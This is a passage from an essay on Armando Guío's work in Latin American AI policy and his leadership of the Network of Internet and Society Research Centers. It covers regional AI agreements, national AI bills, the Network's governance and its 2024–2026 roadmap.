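Levy Daniel answered that governments also learn bad things from each other. Venezuela, El Salvador and Nicaragua had passed criminal laws that served to censor speech, and authoritarian governments elsewhere had borrowed the troubling parts of a German law on online content. Sharing the results of experiments is different from copying statutes, so this objection does not refute a proposal to share them, but it does mean that the countries would have to agree on what counts as success. If one country reports that its new rule removed a great deal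 of harmful content, the others need to know whether that included content from the political opposition.

She also asked what the alliance was for, what it should achieve and whether governments needed to be in it. The essay's only real answer is the shared agenda and regular goals. She doubted that governments would stay committed, because one Argentine administration had published an AI strategy at the end of its term and the next had ignored it. She proposed instead a group of researchers and others who would advise each government when necessary. Such a group could survive an election more easily, but it could not commit any country to sharing data or recognizing another country's tests.

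### Regional agreements and national laws since 2023

By September 2025, Guío was arguing that Latin America and the Caribbean could lead in shaping technology as well as follow. According to the Berkman Klein Center, his *ReVista* essay looks back on Colombia's AI strategy and its reception, and considers what "a more aggressive and adaptive AI agenda" for Latin America might involve. The Center's notice lists no specific proposals.

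Regional cooperation has grown since the 2023 essay. The October meeting ended with the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI, and a second summit, in Montevideo in October 2024, produced another declaration. At the third, in Santo Domingo in June 2026, more than 20 countries approved a plan for 2026 and 2027 that covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). They also agreed to set up a group of specialists on disinformation, the danger that came first in the 2021 paper.

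In Santo Domingo the countries made an existing working group permanent and promised to meet every year, which partly answers Levy Daniel's worry about commitment. The promise is still untested, and the Santo Domingo meeting came twenty months after the Montevideo summit, with no summit in 2025. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that the best measure of success would be how many countries turned their commitments into policy.

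In November 2026, Latin American countries, Spain and others agreed to create an Ibero-American AI Alliance, as reported in Inversor Latam's *Se creará la Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial con apoyo regional* (2026). This agreement looks even more like the sixth measure. The alliance is meant to support a shared data space for AI systems that serve the public, in which each country decides what to share and on what terms. This gives it at least one definite task, which Levy Daniel had found missing from the 2023 proposal. The agreement was to go to a summit of heads of state in Madrid for adoption.

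A month later, on December 2, governments adopted a regional digital and AI agenda with 36 goals, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA*. It is the latest in a series that ECLAC coordinates. In 2021, Guío and his co-authors cited an earlier agenda that already included a goal of making digital rules more consistent across the region, so governments were working on this before he recommended it. UNESCO and CAF had also planned the Santiago meeting before the essay came out, and the ANPD and CAF began work on Brazil's sandbox in the same month, so the essay fits these developments well but cannot have started them.

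National laws have not followed his advice as closely. Legislators in 13 countries introduced 193 AI initiatives between January 2021 and mid-September 2025 without working from a common draft. Peru passed the region's first AI law in 2023. Derechos Digitales' *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región*, a study of lawmaking in Brazil, Colombia and Peru, warns of fragmented regulation. When legislators share a model, it is usually European, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, by contrast, has pledged not to regulate AI preemptively, according to AS/COA's *What Argentina Needs to Fulfill its AI Ambitions*.

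Colombia may now adopt the kind of law that Guío and his co-authors advised against in 2021. Bill 025 of 2026, which was before the House of Representatives in August, would require risk assessments, human oversight and monitoring for AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights, with penalties for non-compliance. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that the country needs rules but argues that it lacks the institutions, expertise and enforcement capacity to make them work. The bill also faces the problem that Levy Daniel described in Argentina, because the party that introduced it has since left office.

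## Running a worldwide network of research centers

In their 2023 essay, Guío and Sylvan urged Latin American governments to share what they learned. As executive director of the Network, Guío has had to encourage similar sharing among its member centers, but he cannot force them to cooperate.

### Who decides

The Network of Centers' undated governance page, *Network Participation*, describes two kinds of member. Participating centers are academic centers that mainly study the internet and society. Affiliated participants are other institutions with some work in the field, such as think tanks. An Executive Committee of senior people from the founding centers directs the Network. Under these rules, a center that joined later can take part in projects but has no seat on the committee. Digital Watch's *Network of Internet and Society Research Centres* describes a steering committee of eight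 centers, probably the same body, since the Network had eight founders.

The committee works by "rough consensus", a phrase from the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. They go ahead with a proposal once they have dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree, rather than putting it to a vote. This suits a group of independent universities, but it gives the most influence to people who attend the meetings.

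The participating centers are supposed to take turns running the Secretariat. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin ran it first, from 2012, according to HIIG's *NET mundial and Network of Centers in Sao Paulo* (2014). By 2018 the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) had taken over.

The executive director of such a network can call meetings, circulate proposals, introduce centers to one another and look for partners, but he cannot assign research to a center, spend its money or commit the Network to a policy. These limits follow from the Network's structure, not from a published job description. Guío's messages to members are consistent with them. He invites and encourages members, and he signs on behalf of the Secretariat or the Executive Committee.

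The founders' control may be changing. At the annual meeting in Bangkok on October 17 and 18, 2024, Sandra Cortesi, by then at the University of Zurich, and Wolfgang Schulz, a director of HIIG, were to present a new governance model. *The World at a Digital Crossroads* (Network of Centers, 2024), the meeting's agenda, reserved that session for members, and the model's content is not public. The model seems to have been unfinished in April 2025, when Guío wrote that a series of internal calls would help develop "a model of collaboration and governance that encourages broad participation". *Internal Reflection and Collaboration Calls* (De Martin, 2025), a reply to Guío, includes his message.

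It is also unclear where the Secretariat is now based. Messages that members received in 2026 from a sender called "NoC @HIIG" do not establish that it has returned to Berlin. The same name appears on HIIG's *NoC Learning Call August 27th* (2024), sent when Guío was already signing as executive director. HIIG's *Online Learning Call Invite* (2026), sent in March, only advertised an online seminar that the institute was running with the Network's support, and Guío had written for the Secretariat earlier that month. HIIG's *Research Report 2025* (2025) describes the institute as a founding member and a European hub, and does not mention the Secretariat.

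*Global Network of Internet & Society Centers*, an undated personal page that appears to be Elisabeth Sylvan's, offers a better explanation. It says the Network was incubated at the Berkman Klein Center and is now supported "for the first time by its own independent hub". The Bangkok agenda also lists Guío under the Secretariat, without a university affiliation. The Secretariat has most likely become a small separate team, which would make the rule about taking turns out of date.

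### The 2024–2026 Roadmap

The Secretariat consulted the centers, including at a meeting in September 2023, and then drafted the Network of Centers' *Roadmap 2024-2026*. The draft lists Guío as executive director. It cites a publication from 2024 and describes a summer school held that April as upcoming, so he had probably taken the post by April 2024.

The plan had three aims: to make the Network more visible in policy debates, to narrow the gap between what companies and public bodies know about new technology, and to bring centers from different regions and disciplines together with decision makers. The Secretariat kept the five areas of work from its 2017–18 plan almost unchanged:

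| Area | Main plans |
|---|---|
| Internal collaboration | A new website, a newsletter, a shared email directory and a "buddy system" that pairs centers |
| External engagement | Work with policymakers, research sprints and regional hubs |
| Shared knowledge | Online seminars known as learning calls, joint courses, open teaching materials, data sharing, desk swaps and summer schools |
| Research | Commentary on global debates, policy recommendations, training in research methods and links with advocacy groups |
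| Events | An annual meeting, smaller regional meetings and events on particular themes |

The roadmap contains no budget or numerical targets. Much of it covers things that the Secretariat would "explore" or that centers were "encouraged" to try. A Secretariat without authority can do little more than that, but such wording also makes it hard to tell whether the plan has failed.

### Quick help for governments

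The most ambitious plan was a rapid-response mechanism for policymakers. Several centers had told the Secretariat that they needed to react faster to real problems and to adapt research from one country for use in another. The Secretariat suggested that the mechanism might take the form of policy laboratories, "applied policy practices", legal clinics or regulatory sandboxes. It did not specify who would receive governments' requests, how quickly they would be answered or who would pay.

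Sandboxes are an odd choice for a rapid response, since Brazil's sandbox was so slow to start. A legal clinic, where students and their teachers work on real problems, can answer a narrow question within weeks, though usually only during term.

Expert groups fit the purpose better. According to the Network of Centers, several governments in Latin America and Africa had asked its centers to assemble specialists to evaluate their AI policies, bills and regulatory plans. The Secretariat offered to help form such groups from the centers' staff. Colombia's expert mission had worked in a similar way for nine months. A ministry with two lawyers and a bill due in a month would benefit greatly from having the names of people who had already worked on a neighboring country's bill.

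The roadmap does not name the governments that asked for help. Neither the Bangkok agenda nor the Secretariat's messages to members about its work in 2025 and 2026 mention a rapid-response mechanism or an expert group for any of them. Some of the work may be confidential, since a government may not want to reveal that it needed help, and if so, outsiders cannot judge how good the help was.

The Secretariat also hoped to give its own feedback on new bills, based on the centers' studies. This is hard to reconcile with the Network's rule against formal policy positions, because commenting usefully on a bill is difficult without taking a position on it, especially if centers in Berlin and Delhi disagree. The Secretariat could avoid this problem by sending legislators the studies under their authors' names, including studies that disagree with each other.

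The closest thing to a working model is in Thailand, where the local branch of the Digital Asia Hub helped set up an AI governance clinic within the government's Electronic Transactions Development Agency. The clinic, now called the AI Governance Center, has fellows from universities, law firms and technology companies, so the agency can consult outside specialists.

Members met the center's staff and fellows on the second afternoon in Bangkok. According to the Network of Centers, the session was to open with ten-minute reports on AI governance, particularly legislation, from Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and North Africa, and North America. The Thai guests would then describe their own work and the country's pending AI law. The agenda lists 11 of them for the remaining 85 minutes, so there cannot have been much time for questions. Still, a researcher from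 Rio or Cairo could see how a clinic operates within a government agency. The hub and the agency built the clinic, not the Secretariat, and the roadmap already cites it as earlier work.

### Research sprints and regional hubs

In a research sprint, several centers work together briefly on a new issue and produce case studies or recommendations for particular users. Earlier sprints covered educational innovation and democratic reform. Another, on digital self-determination, was part of "Ethics of Digitalisation", a two-year project that began in August 2020. According to HIIG's *Global network for internet research*, the project's main partners were HIIG, the Berkman Klein Center, the Digital Asia Hub and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator funded it.

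That project had a funder and a fixed group of partners. For 2024 to 2026, the Secretariat offered training and mentoring in the method but did not name a new sprint, subject or funder. None of the earlier project's main partners was in Latin America or Africa, so centers there would benefit from learning the method, but they would need a grant to use it.

Regional hubs also need someone to run them. Fifteen institutes launched the European Hub in 2017, and HIIG agreed to develop and coordinate it for two years, according to HIIG's *European Hub for Internet and Society Research launched* (2017). It has since grown to 58 institutions. In the roadmap, the Secretariat reported enthusiasm for new hubs in Africa and North America, but only encouraged other regions to consider one. It did not name Latin America, where Guío had wanted a hub since 2018. There is no sign that a new hub has opened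 in any of these places.

### Generative AI and the other research subjects

The Secretariat proposed nine subjects for joint research: generative AI, quantum technology, virtual and augmented reality, work, elections, well-being, children and young people, regulatory experiments and the creative arts. Guío has long been interested in young people and regulatory experiments, but many centers share those interests, and the consultation could have produced the same list under another director.

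The Network of Centers' first aim on generative AI was to find ways to coordinate countries' rules while allowing for their different institutions and cultures. Regulators could do this without identical laws. For example, Chile could accept a safety test that a company had already passed in Brazil if both countries agreed on what the test should measure.

The Secretariat also wanted several academic disciplines to study the effects of AI governance models. A network of researchers from different fields is well suited to this, because lawyers can establish whether a company published a legally required notice and sociologists can find out whether anyone read it.

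The third part of the plan concerned inclusion and what policymakers, teachers and companies should do about it. The roadmap does not define inclusion, which could mean internet access, which languages a model handles well, or who takes part in designing it. Each meaning would call for different research. Centers in Southeast Asia and Africa might have supplied a definition, since they had asked to join the buddy system to plan studies of generative AI. No joint study from such a pairing is visible.

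The visible results are more modest. Centers contributed to the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models in health care, which are AI models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. This work predates the roadmap, which cites it as an example to follow. In June 2026, the Network supported a learning call on generative AI and the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, according to the DSA Observatory's *Learning Call (25 June)* (2026). That August, another call in the series covered a question close to Guío's concerns in 2018, as HBI's *Protection of Minors Online and Social Media Bans* (2026) announced.

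Both calls came from a series on European law that HIIG ran with partners in Hamburg and Amsterdam, so they are not the comparison of governance models across regions that the Secretariat had in mind.

### HEMISPHERES

The most specific plan for Latin American universities was HEMISPHERES, which several centers developed with the Secretariat. Researchers from Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean would study technology regulation together and work more closely with advocacy groups. Junior researchers from Latin America and the Caribbean would get support and the chance to work with experienced colleagues and industry leaders.

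The roadmap described HEMISPHERES as a "funding proposal". By October 2024, the Bangkok agenda listed it as "a new collaboration" and set aside half an hour to present it as a possible model for other regions. Two of the four panelists came from Colombian universities, one from Peru and one from Spain. One of the Colombians was Víctor Muñoz, Guío's co-author from 2021.

The new wording could mean that a grant had come through, or only that the partners had agreed to apply for one. It is still unclear whether anyone funded HEMISPHERES. If someone did, it would matter which universities control the budget, because a European university that holds the money can easily end up choosing the research questions too.

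### From New York to the calls on academic freedom

The Network was most publicly active in 2024. It held at least six learning calls by the end of August, and in April it joined a summer school in India on platform regulation and democracy. In September it took part in an event at the United Nations in New York on digital public goods, such as open software and data that anyone may use. Guío told members that the Secretariat was organizing the event with Mexico, Poland, Germany and several organizations, but the Wikimedia Foundation's invitation lists the Network as one of many co-sponsors, which probably better reflects how much of the work it did. The event was set for September 21, the day before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. That was too late to change much in the agreement, though the event could still influence how governments carried it out.

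In Bangkok, Guío gave a five-minute update on the Secretariat, moderated a two-hour discussion about working with governments, companies, the media and communities, and reported to members on the roadmap. On January 10, 2025, he announced a review of the centers' and the Secretariat's work in 2024 in *NoC 2024 Progress Report* (Guio Espanol, 2025). No equivalent for 2025 has appeared.

Guío had no authority over the centers, but his next project was to help them coordinate their proposals for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting. The forum was due to take place in Norway in 2025 and had invited proposals for sessions. On February 25, Guío sent the centers a shared spreadsheet where they could post proposals or join another center's. They had until March 5 to join one, a week before the forum's own deadline. Bottino (2025) soon told the list that ITS Rio had added its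 proposals and was looking for partners. The spreadsheet required almost no resources, and it let a small center join a panel without having to organize one.

The Secretariat proposed its own session on what other academic centers could learn from the Network. The IGF (2025) listed it as an open forum with Guío as a speaker and moderator, though the listing does not prove that the session took place. Three of the five listed speakers, Guío, Sylvan and Muñoz, had each already written about AI policy with at least one of the other two.

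By April 2025, Guío wrote, geopolitical tensions had made the centers' international work harder and had limited, and sometimes compromised, their funding. The Executive Committee responded with internal calls. Juan Carlos De Martin, a codirector of the Nexa Center in Turin, was to lead the first, about academic freedom, on May 15. He asked members to contribute their experiences or "tangible fears", such as proposed laws. The call was off the record, which allowed people under pressure from their own governments to speak more freely but left no public result.

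HIIG's account of 2025 is more concrete. With GIZ, the German development agency, and partners in Bangladesh, India and Vietnam, it developed two short courses in digital skills for students outside science and technology, then a third for university staff. There was also a spring school in Delhi on women, AI and the future of work. HIIG presents all of this as part of the Network's educational work, but it describes the courses as drawing on its own expertise and does not say what the Secretariat contributed.

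The last annual meeting with a public record was in Bangkok. The roadmap included a request for venues for 2025 and 2026, but no announcement of either meeting has been found, and HIIG's summary of the Network's 2025 work does not mention an annual meeting. The Network may have skipped a year because of the money problems Guío described, or it may have held a members-only meeting without publicity.

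Several smaller plans, including the buddy system, the desk swaps and new ways of sharing data, also have no visible results. This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because researchers who exchange offices for a month seldom announce it publicly. A regional hub or a service for governments would be easier to notice.

### Who leads

Centers from the Global South were prominent in Bangkok. Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza of ITS Rio was to give the opening keynote, and three of the five regional reports on AI governance came from centers in Rwanda, Brazil and Egypt. But people from European institutions moderated five of the seven sessions that had a moderator. Celina Bottino of ITS Rio and Guío moderated the other two. Cortesi and Schulz, who presented the governance model, also worked at European institutions.

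African participation depended on very few people. Isobel Acquah of the Center for Law and Innovation in Rwanda and Nagham El Houssamy of the American University in Cairo each had four of the nine places on the program that went to people from African institutions.

The balance was different at the session the Secretariat planned for the IGF, where it chose the speakers itself and gave most of the places to the Global South. Three of the five speakers, including Guío, were listed under Latin America, one under Africa and one under North America.

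Membership is spreading more slowly. Two of the five centers that joined in March 2026 are in the Global South, according to the message in the Nexa Center's archive. One, at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia, studies digital democracy and human oversight of AI. The other, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, builds prototypes of AI tools for policymaking and trains public servants, work close to the practical help promised to governments in the roadmap. Neither center can sit on the Executive Committee unless the new governance model has changed the rules.
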